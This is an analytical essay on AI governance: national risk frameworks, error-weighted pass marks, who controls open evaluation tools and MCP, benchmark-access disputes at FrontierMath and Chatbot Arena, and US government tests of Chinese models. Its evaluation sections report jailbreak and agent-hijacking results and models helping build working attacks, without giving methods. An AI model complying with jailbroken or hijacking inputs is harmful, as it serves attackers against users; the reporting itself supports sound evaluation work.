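Official frameworks differ most in what they aim to protect. The American entry in this table describes NIST's current framework, which the White House has ordered to be revised.

| | Whom or what the framework protects | The government's own reason |
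|---|---|---|
| **United States:** NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society, the environment and the planet | To help organisations manage the risks of AI and make it trustworthy |
| **EU:** AI Act (2024) | People's health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment | To encourage trustworthy AI and give the single market common rules |
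| **China:** rules on generative AI (2023) and AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) | National security, social order, public interests and the rights of citizens and organisations | To let AI develop healthily while keeping it safe and under control |

China's 2023 rules require AI-generated content to follow the Core Socialist Values and not to disrupt economic or social order, as Al-Maamari notes. The twelve official values include patriotism and harmony as well as equality and the rule of law. The rules bind companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public.

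China's national committee on cybersecurity standards publishes guidance called the AI Safety Governance Framework, and issued a second version in 2025. The framework calls for AI that puts people first and is used for good. Many of the risks it lists would be familiar to European and American policymakers, including privacy breaches, cyberattacks, discrimination and loss of human control over AI. Others more closely reflect Chinese official priorities. The 2024 version warns that AI could be used to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and that it could disrupt the traditional social order by changing people's views of work, childbearing and education.

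The framework classes new views of childbearing as a risk before anyone has shown that they do harm, though some people would welcome them. A Chinese official could defend these entries by saying that every government wants to limit social disruption. A term as broad as "social order" also gives officials wide discretion. "Fundamental rights" is also broad, but the EU's Charter lists these rights and independent courts interpret them.

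The EU and China both list discrimination as a risk, while the US government wants to remove references to diversity from its own framework. Some US criteria are also unknown. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published the text as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

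### The order to revise NIST's framework

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its framework. Its reason was that AI systems should be built with free speech in mind, and that the AI federal agencies buy should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

The free-speech reason is strongest for misinformation. People who fear that officials will label inconvenient opinions as false have a serious concern, and they can fairly say that the original framework was not neutral on the matter. The reason also applies somewhat to diversity, if developers adjust a model's answers to promote it. It has little to do with climate change, because estimating how much electricity a data centre uses does not restrict anybody's speech.

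NIST does not seem to have carried out the order yet. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks, along with testing Chinese models for party talking points and censorship. In August, it still described the revision as in progress in a notice attached to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

How much the revision changes will depend on how NIST interprets the three terms. NIST can hardly keep the recommendation in version 1.0 that organisations prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion among the staff who manage AI risks. Other passages are less clear cases. The framework lists harm to the environment and the planet, a category broader than climate change, among the possible effects of AI. It also lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. NIST could keep both passages if it reads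 the order narrowly, or delete both if it reads the order broadly.

How each version was developed also matters for neutrality. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page says that NIST developed version 1.0 through an open process of workshops and public comment on several drafts. Participants could influence which harms to include. The White House has already decided part of the revision, so even a well-run consultation on it would be less open than the first.

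Organisations abroad that use the framework can keep using version 1.0, because NIST cannot withdraw copies they have already downloaded. Companies can also still assess misinformation, since the framework is voluntary. The change matters more for organisations that use the framework as a checklist, because they may stop looking for harms it no longer lists.

A government can also rename a technology without changing its legal definition. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The White House argued that the technology had advanced beyond simple automation and imitation of human intelligence. But the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, according to *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, a Space.com article on how NASA was complying. That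 definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the new term could apply even to an ordinary spam filter.

The State Department now requires the new term "super intelligence" in speeches, emails and official titles but exempts legal language, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems that greatly exceed human abilities, so American and foreign negotiators could agree on a sentence about it and mean different things. The exemption for legal language reduces this danger.

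### How a pass mark weighs one error against another

Even people who agree on what counts as unsafe may disagree about how much evidence should keep a system off the market. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) explains why. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*. For example, people rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

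The argument can be made exact for AI testing. Suppose a regulator has to block or clear a system that is unsafe with probability p. Blocking a safe system costs B, clearing an unsafe one costs C, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then

- of blocking: (1 − p) × B
- of clearing: p × C

Blocking is better when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × B. Rearranging this gives

p > B / (B + C).

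The regulator should block the system when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds the harm of blocking a safe system divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of allowing an unsafe one.

Suppose Arden, which exports AI, rates the harm of wrongly blocking a system at 4 and of wrongly clearing one at 6. Its threshold for blocking is therefore 4/10, or 0.4. Belmont imports AI and has few specialists to repair any damage, so it rates the same harms at 1 and 9, for a threshold of 0.1. Both receive the same test report, which puts the probability that a system is unsafe at 0.25.

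| | Mark | Expected cost of blocking | Expected cost of clearing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arden** | 0.4 | 0.75 × 4 = 3 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | Clear |
| **Belmont** | 0.1 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | Block |

Neither country has misread the evidence, and more expertise would not by itself lead them to agree on a threshold. If Arden wrote its threshold into an international standard, Belmont would have to approve a system that it had good reason to block.

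Readers can also use the formula in reverse to work out which weights a published threshold implies, even if its sponsor calls the threshold purely technical. For example, a threshold of 0.2 is right only for someone who thinks a wrong clearance is four times as bad as a wrong block, because 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4.

Most tests have pass marks for scores or error rates instead of probabilities, and these marks are harder to interpret. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published security requirements for generative AI, TC260-003, under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. Both limits allow a 5% error rate, but they can lead to very different numbers of errors. If users ask a million questions, of which 1% ought to be refused, a model exactly at both limits would wrongly answer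 500 and wrongly refuse 49,500, or 99 wrong refusals for each wrong answer. Whether that is too cautious depends on how harmful the 500 answers are, and officials' values also affect which questions belong in each set.

The harm from an error can also depend on whom it affects. ISO and IEC give the example of a system that checks passengers' identities before they board a plane. Failing to recognise a passenger may do more harm if that passenger belongs to a group that others stereotype as terrorists. A system with the same error rate for every group can therefore still harm some groups more than others.

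### Reporting probabilities instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave others to decide what to do. He pointed out that a scientist cannot know every way people will use a result. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be good enough for giving it to animals but not to children, so no single standard of acceptance would suit both.

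His advice works well for Arden and Belmont. If the testers report 0.25 without setting a threshold, each country can weigh the consequences for itself instead of accepting the other's judgment. This makes tests that many countries use considerably more neutral, with almost no downside.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.25 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.25, and so must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. That seems right in principle, but testers must still make many practical decisions before they can calculate any number.

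Heather Douglas developed this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes people less likely to overlook a danger but more likely to regulate a harmless chemical. Scientists therefore start weighing these errors before anyone calculates a probability.

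People who grade AI models face similar choices. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which 40 are clearly harmful and 20 are borderline. Its rate of harmful answers is 20% if graders don't count the borderline ones as harmful and 30% if they do. If the limit is 25%, the graders' instructions determine whether the model passes. Testers can reduce the problem by reporting both rates and publishing examples of borderline answers. They still have to decide what "harmful" means, and reporting both rates won't resolve disagreements about that.

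Jeffrey's reply deals with thresholds much better than with definitions. NIST's framework already follows much of his advice because it gives no pass or fail result, yet Americans are still arguing over which harms it should mention.

Some instruments need a threshold, because a company either gets a certificate or does not, and an authority has to decide whether a product may be sold. The body that sets the threshold should publish how much weight it gave each kind of error, so that other countries can see whether they agree. A small ministry without a statistician may want more help than a probability alone. A sponsor could offer it several thresholds and state the relative weight each gives to the two kinds of error, and the ministry could choose the one that fits its circumstances.

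## Who controls open test tools and industry protocols

A ministry that disagrees with a threshold in an open-source test tool can change it in its own copy, but the sponsor still decides which changes enter the official version, who may use the tool's name and what to build next. These powers matter most when others rely on the official version.

### Four projects and who runs them

Britain's AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, in May 2024. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation develops AI Verify, a framework and toolkit for testing AI systems, and Project Moonshot, which tests large language models with benchmarks and simulated attacks. According to its *About the Foundation* page, the foundation is a non-profit and a wholly owned subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, produces AILuminate, which grades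 chat models on their responses to prompts in 12 categories of hazard.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, introduced it in 2024. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

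| | Who pays | Who decides | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | The British government, with code from outside contributors | AISI | All the code |
| **AI Verify and Project Moonshot** | IMDA as owner, with contributions from members | Premier Members by vote, under IMDA's ownership | The code and technical documentation |
| **AILuminate** | MLCommons and its sponsors | MLCommons | Sample prompts and a practice evaluator |
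| **AAIF and MCP** | Member companies, through dues | A board on money and new projects, maintainers on MCP itself | MCP's specification and code |

### What the licence gives away

Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. AI Verify and MCP use the Apache License 2.0, which also lets users rely on any patents that contributors hold on their contributions, but withdraws that permission from anyone who sues over patents in the software. Neither licence requires users to publish their changes, so a developer could alter Inspect's scoring in private and announce only the score.

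MCP's rules limit the risk that its sponsor will make later versions proprietary, because official releases use the Apache licence and the maintainers can make exceptions only for other open licences.

None of these licences gives users a vote on the official version, the right to use its name as their own, or access to test questions that the sponsor has never published.

### Who approves changes

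Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but only people with write access to the official copy can accept it. For Inspect, that decision ultimately rests with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which its *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists as the author. AISI says more than 50 people had contributed by late 2024, including some from other safety institutes and leading AI developers. AISI's *Inspect* explains that users can add new scoring methods through separate packages, so they have little need for the institute's approval. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. AISI's control over the core code is therefore fairly harmless.

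Control over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) matters more, because a connection works only if the software at both ends follows the same specification. Under MCP's rules, people hold positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. A group of Core Maintainers steers the specification. The Lead Maintainers belong to this group, appoint and remove its other members, and can veto any decision.

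Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. In April 2026, Delimarsky took that role and an engineer from Amazon Web Services became a Core Maintainer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026). The other five Core Maintainers include people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to the rules, so the other Core Maintainers can't start a process to remove the Lead Maintainers' veto. A change also needs the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, currently six of eight, and the consent of a Linux Foundation company.

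Anthropic's employees thus kept the final say after the donation. The project was open about this, telling users in Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that "little changes". The main change is that Anthropic no longer owns MCP's legal home. Its claim that MCP is "vendor-neutral" fits the written rules, under which Soria Parra would keep his veto if he moved to another company. But no competitor has comparable power while Anthropic employs both Lead Maintainers. Both must record their decisions where all the maintainers can see them, so rivals would probably notice a veto that mainly helped Claude.

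### Seats for sale

The Agentic AI Foundation sells three levels of membership. For companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, dues are:

- Platinum, $350,000, with a guaranteed seat on the governing board
- Gold, $200,000, with a say in electing a shared seat
- Silver, $5,000 to $75,000 depending on staff numbers, with no board seat

Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free but can't vote. The foundation allows only eight Platinum members and lists that level as unavailable. Eight American companies took all the places as founders: Anthropic, AWS, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba joined as Gold members and currently can't buy a guaranteed seat.

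These seats let the eight companies decide much of the foundation's future work. The board sets the budget and approves new projects. A technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member reviews the proposals (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). The foundation had 247 member organisations by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), so about 3% of them hold all the seats on that committee. However, the foundation records the committee's meetings, and outsiders can watch them. The board also has no authority over MCP's technical direction.

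The day after the launch, a participant on a web standards mailing list described the arrangement as "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* that such fees mostly pay administrators' and managers' salaries. That is a good reason to charge members, but it doesn't explain why only eight can have a guaranteed seat.

The charter of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation also divides members into Premier Members, who each have one vote on its strategy and on which products to develop, and General Members, who have none. Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Launches the AI Verify Foundation* (2023) lists the first seven Premier Members as Aicadium, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. IBM owns Red Hat, and Aicadium was the AI centre of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, so IBM and the Singapore state could each count on two votes. A quorum was five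 members, three of whom could carry a decision.

The membership has since changed. IMDA has a single vote, but as owner it could presumably overrule the members. Their rights come from contracts, and they have none of the rights that company law gives to a company's own members. The committee's meetings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, so an outsider can read all of AI Verify's code without learning why the committee preferred one project to another.

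### Names and hidden prompts

MLCommons' AILuminate suite has over 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons publishes a small set of them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, and supplies a larger practice set on request. Only MLCommons can run the official test. It uses a secret set of prompts and a private evaluator (the software that judges the answers), according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*.

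MLCommons also owns the AILuminate name. Under its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, publishing results from the sample or practice prompts is "strictly prohibited", and nobody may compare an AILuminate grade with a result from another benchmark. The first rule sensibly stops developers from advertising grades on prompts they may have used for training, but it also applies to a researcher who finds that a model answers the practice prompts dangerously.

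The licence on the sample prompts lets that researcher publish the model's answers, so in effect the rule restricts only naming AILuminate. Many countries' trademark laws allow truthful references to a product. MLCommons might therefore struggle to enforce the rule against a critic who never agreed to its terms.

Developers can prepare for the official test with an online practice version, which uses the private evaluator and a random half of the full prompt set. Readers see only the official grades, and MLCommons decides which companies' grades to publish. For the first full version of the benchmark, it chose the companies of greatest public interest and let sponsors opt in, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. Sponsors benefit from that option even if MLCommons grades every model by the same rules, because a sponsor that expects a poor grade can stay out.

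### Copying a project to escape its sponsor

Users who dislike how a sponsor runs an open project can fork it, which means copying the code and developing it independently. This is a practical remedy for Inspect. A university that forked it would immediately have a working test tool and could keep running its existing tasks, but would need to find programmers to maintain the tool.

A fork of AILuminate would start without the secret prompts, the private evaluator and the name that buyers recognise. If its makers needed ten minutes to write and check each prompt, 24,000 new prompts in one language would take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Buyers still couldn't compare the fork's grades with AILuminate's.

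Anyone can copy MCP, but replacing it is hard. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, there were already more than 10,000 public MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data through the protocol, at the time of the donation. If a fork changed the message format and 500 of those servers adopted it, the fork's users could reach only about 5% of them, so even people who dislike how the protocol is developing would find it hard to leave.

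Very large companies are better placed to make a fork succeed. If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all moved their products to one, the people who run servers would have a strong reason to follow. The possibility of a fork therefore does constrain Anthropic, but it protects Anthropic's biggest competitors much better than it protects a start-up or a ministry.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A test's sponsor can also have access to it that others lack. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI did not mention that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of them. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this, which OpenAI gave shortly before announcing its o3 model that December.

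Even then, Epoch AI didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. The full arrangement became public in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors hadn't been told about it. According to The Decoder's report on the post, more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most had believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

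Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded that the organization should have insisted on being open with them. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used them to develop o3. Outsiders couldn't check either statement. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of problems with solutions hidden from OpenAI, so it couldn't yet confirm the score OpenAI had reported for o3.

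In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It could test any company's models and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors could not get the same access without it.

Epoch AI has since published scores that help show whether this access mattered. OpenAI can see all 290 private problems in the three lower tiers, but Epoch AI withholds the solutions to 53 of them. In the hardest tier, Epoch AI withholds 20 of the 48 problems entirely. The table uses results from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

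| OpenAI model and tier | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The gap in the first row is consistent with access having helped, but it could easily be chance. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the gap would need to be about 15 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The Tier 4 results show the opposite pattern, perhaps because the problems Epoch AI held back are easier. So there is no good evidence that access raised OpenAI's scores, though a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

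### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer before learning which models they were. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected contests themselves and asked the anonymous models who had made them, to find models that companies were testing privately. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

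"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A company could test many versions and make public only the one that scored best. If all 27 were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights had received a combined 29.7%. To test how much this data improves performance, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

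The Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that a provider that submits fewer models has not been treated unfairly. They argued that new votes after a model's release would correct a lucky score. They added that ArenaHard, unlike the live Arena, uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions. They declined to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not test those models.

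The point about new votes is a strong answer to the problem of luck. If the 27 versions were equally good, the 20 extra points would disappear as votes came in. It is a weaker answer when the versions differ, since private testing then helps a company find the one that Arena voters like best. That model deserves its score in the narrow sense that people preferred it, but a small developer that could afford to test only two versions had less chance of finding one like it. The objection to ArenaHard is also fair, so the 112% is evidence that the data is useful for training but is not an estimate of how far anyone rose on the leaderboard.

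### Self-interest as a source of money

Sponsors can argue that somebody has to pay for this work, and that few will fund a tool that does nothing for them. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI funded FrontierMath. The sponsors of the other projects have been fairly open about their hopes. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, presented Inspect as part of "UK leadership on AI safety", according to Computing's *UK AI Safety Institute releases 'Inspect' toolset to evaluate AI models*. IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) links AI Verify to Singapore's role in developing international standards.

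Companies gain more directly. Resaro, a Premier Member of the AI Verify Foundation, sells independent testing of AI systems, according to TechNode Global, so it benefits if more customers expect such tests. Sponsors of AILuminate can get an official grade to show their customers. Any tool that others build for MCP can work with Claude, so Anthropic doesn't have to build it. The same tool can also work with ChatGPT and Gemini, and this shared benefit is the best argument for letting a company with a commercial motive lead the project.

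The funding has kept Inspect in development, and AISI issued a new version in September 2026, more than two years after the first. If a later British government lost interest, the open licence would let other users continue the work from the last release. Open licences give users less protection against a sponsor that stays and steers the project towards its own needs.

Visible code limits some kinds of abuse. If a sponsor slipped a line favouring one developer into Inspect, any competitor who read the code could expose it. But reading code would have revealed little about the advantages at FrontierMath, which came from a contract, or those at Chatbot Arena, which came from a testing policy and the way contests were shared out. Visible code also doesn't let outsiders check hidden questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more after finding errors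 in 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The benchmark had by then been in use for a year and a half.

Benchmark developers can also raise money without selling exclusive access. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, gave a grant for a later Epoch AI benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. Anyone can read the problems and try them. Epoch AI charges for the programs that check proposed solutions, and commits in *FrontierMath* to granting access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". A company can therefore no longer pay for exclusive access, though the fee may still keep out poorer users.

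## How test design affects government evaluations of foreign models

A government that tests foreign models decides who sees the questions, as the sponsor of a private benchmark does. It also decides which rivals to compare the models with and what to announce. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, one of them with its British counterpart.

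### What a tester has to choose

A tester makes at least eight choices before announcing a result:

- topics, such as mathematics, hacking or politics
- tasks within each topic, and whether to keep them secret
- comparison models, which may be the strongest rivals or the closest in price
- settings, including how long a model may work and whether its safeguards are on
- scoring, such as whether a half-finished task earns anything
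- aggregation, or how much each topic adds to the overall score
- wording of the headline
- timing, since the same score looks worse once newer rivals appear

Suppose a foreign model solves 90% of a set of maths problems and 40% of a set of hacking tasks, while a domestic model solves 85% and 60%. A tester can accurately report either model as ahead, depending on how the test is designed. On maths alone, the foreign model leads. If both topics count equally, the domestic model leads by 72.5% to 65%. But if the tester leaves the domestic model's safeguards on, and they block half of the hacking tasks it would have solved, its average drops to 57.5% and the foreign model leads again.

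### CAISI's duties to American industry

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out CAISI's mission in June 2025. CAISI is industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and possible backdoors or malign influence in adversaries' systems. It pursues American dominance of standards and represents US interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

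The same office therefore tests Chinese products and helps American ones compete with them. In March 2026, CAISI's focus areas included shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI (NIST, 2026). In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) described the creation of CAISI as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards competitiveness. That is largely right, although CAISI's mission still covers several serious risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists essentially the same duties under a new name.

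This mandate gives CAISI a reason to prefer results that make American companies look good. Its reports show how much that preference could have affected the tests.

### Politics, language and "adversary AI"

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. NIST also reported that when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

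The release also said that DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, but the difference depended on the language of the question. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In English, V3.1 was therefore worse by 2 or 3 percentage points, a smaller difference than "four times as many" suggests.

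CAISI was clearer about language in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who used only Chinese would therefore have judged the model far more censored than a tester who used only Spanish. These figures can't be compared with those from the September evaluation because CAISI had since added questions.

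The political questions in both reports covered only the Chinese government's narratives, as the White House's AI Action Plan had asked. An American model could repeat every talking point of its own government and still get a perfect score. The results are useful evidence of Chinese censorship, especially for people who use these models in Chinese, but they don't show which country's models are more neutral on politics in general. Testing that would require disputed claims from several governments, including the American one.

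The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* said the September report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". In the press release, the phrase comes from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who praised an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But CAISI's mission uses almost the same words, so the term was official policy as well as his own rhetoric.

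Lutnick also said the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results provide no evidence about French or Korean models. The later reports quote no ministers and are more cautious, with findings that CAISI calls "probably" true or "mixed".

### What produced the eight-month lag

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation matched it instead with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

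CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields. It kept one secret, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. Another, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, is "semi-private", meaning a few outsiders may have seen the tasks. NIST published the results for each benchmark.

| Field | Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
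| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| Software | PortBench | No | 44% | 60% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Yes | 74% | 72% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Partly | 46% | 63% |
| Mathematics | Three competition tests | Yes | 96–97% | 92–95% |

V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 in science and beat it in mathematics, so its lag came from the other three fields. CAISI weighted each field equally and combined the answers using a method based on item response theory, which estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. V4 Pro scored 800 overall and Opus 4.6 scored 999. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger model has three times the odds of solving a given task, so Opus 4.6 would have a 75% chance on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance. A university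 that mainly wanted help with mathematics could reasonably ignore this gap.

The secret and semi-private tests account for only part of the lag, because V4 Pro also fell well behind on the public hacking benchmark. That result is less certain because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the tasks.

Training on leaked answers is one possible reason a developer's scores exceed a government's, but there are others. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the 2025 report attributed such differences to the software around the model, limits on its work, the tools available, variations in the data, and chance. CAISI's own scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

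### Which model is cheaper

CAISI's two DeepSeek reports reached different conclusions about cost. In September 2025, GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Any such comparison depends heavily on which American model is chosen. CAISI excluded models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token (a short piece of text), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule was demanding for DeepSeek, because an expensive model would have been easier to undercut, but it was reasonable because buyers usually compare products of similar quality and price.

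CAISI measured the cost of completing a task, which can lead to a different conclusion than comparing list prices. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. Input that the model had already processed and stored cost less, at about $0.015 per million tokens for V4 Pro and $0.075 for GPT-5.4 mini.

Suppose a task needs 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output. If all the input is new, V4 Pro costs about 21 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 12 cents. If 90% of the input is already stored, V4 Pro costs 5.4 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 5.9 cents. V4 Pro is therefore cheaper for long jobs that reuse the same documents, provided both models use similar numbers of tokens.

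CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This prevents a model from seeming cheap because it stops early, but buyers also pay for failed attempts. CAISI excluded PortBench from the cost comparison because its method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of a technical fault in the test of GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro had done badly on both benchmarks, at least against Opus 4.6, so the comparison is poor evidence of its relative cost on the kinds of work where it was weakest.

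### Safeguards on and off

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the American models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are filters around a model that block dangerous requests, and CAISI switched them on only to measure how well they worked. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters throughout, because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without them.

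Both settings made sense for a security agency, which needs to know the most a model can do, which a refusal would hide, and what the public version will help a criminal do. But both settings also made the American models look better, and an ordinary customer couldn't buy a product that matched both sets of results. A company choosing a model for security work would need a test of what the American models can do with their filters on.

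CAISI also took steps that helped GLM-5.2 do well. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its set-up, and it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried could hijack an agent built on it, but it resisted CAISI's purpose-built attacks less well than the American closed models did.

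GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused any of the ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models. CAISI did not test Z.ai's online service, where the company could have added its own filters, and warned that results there might differ.

The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. The two institutes again switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious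 outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

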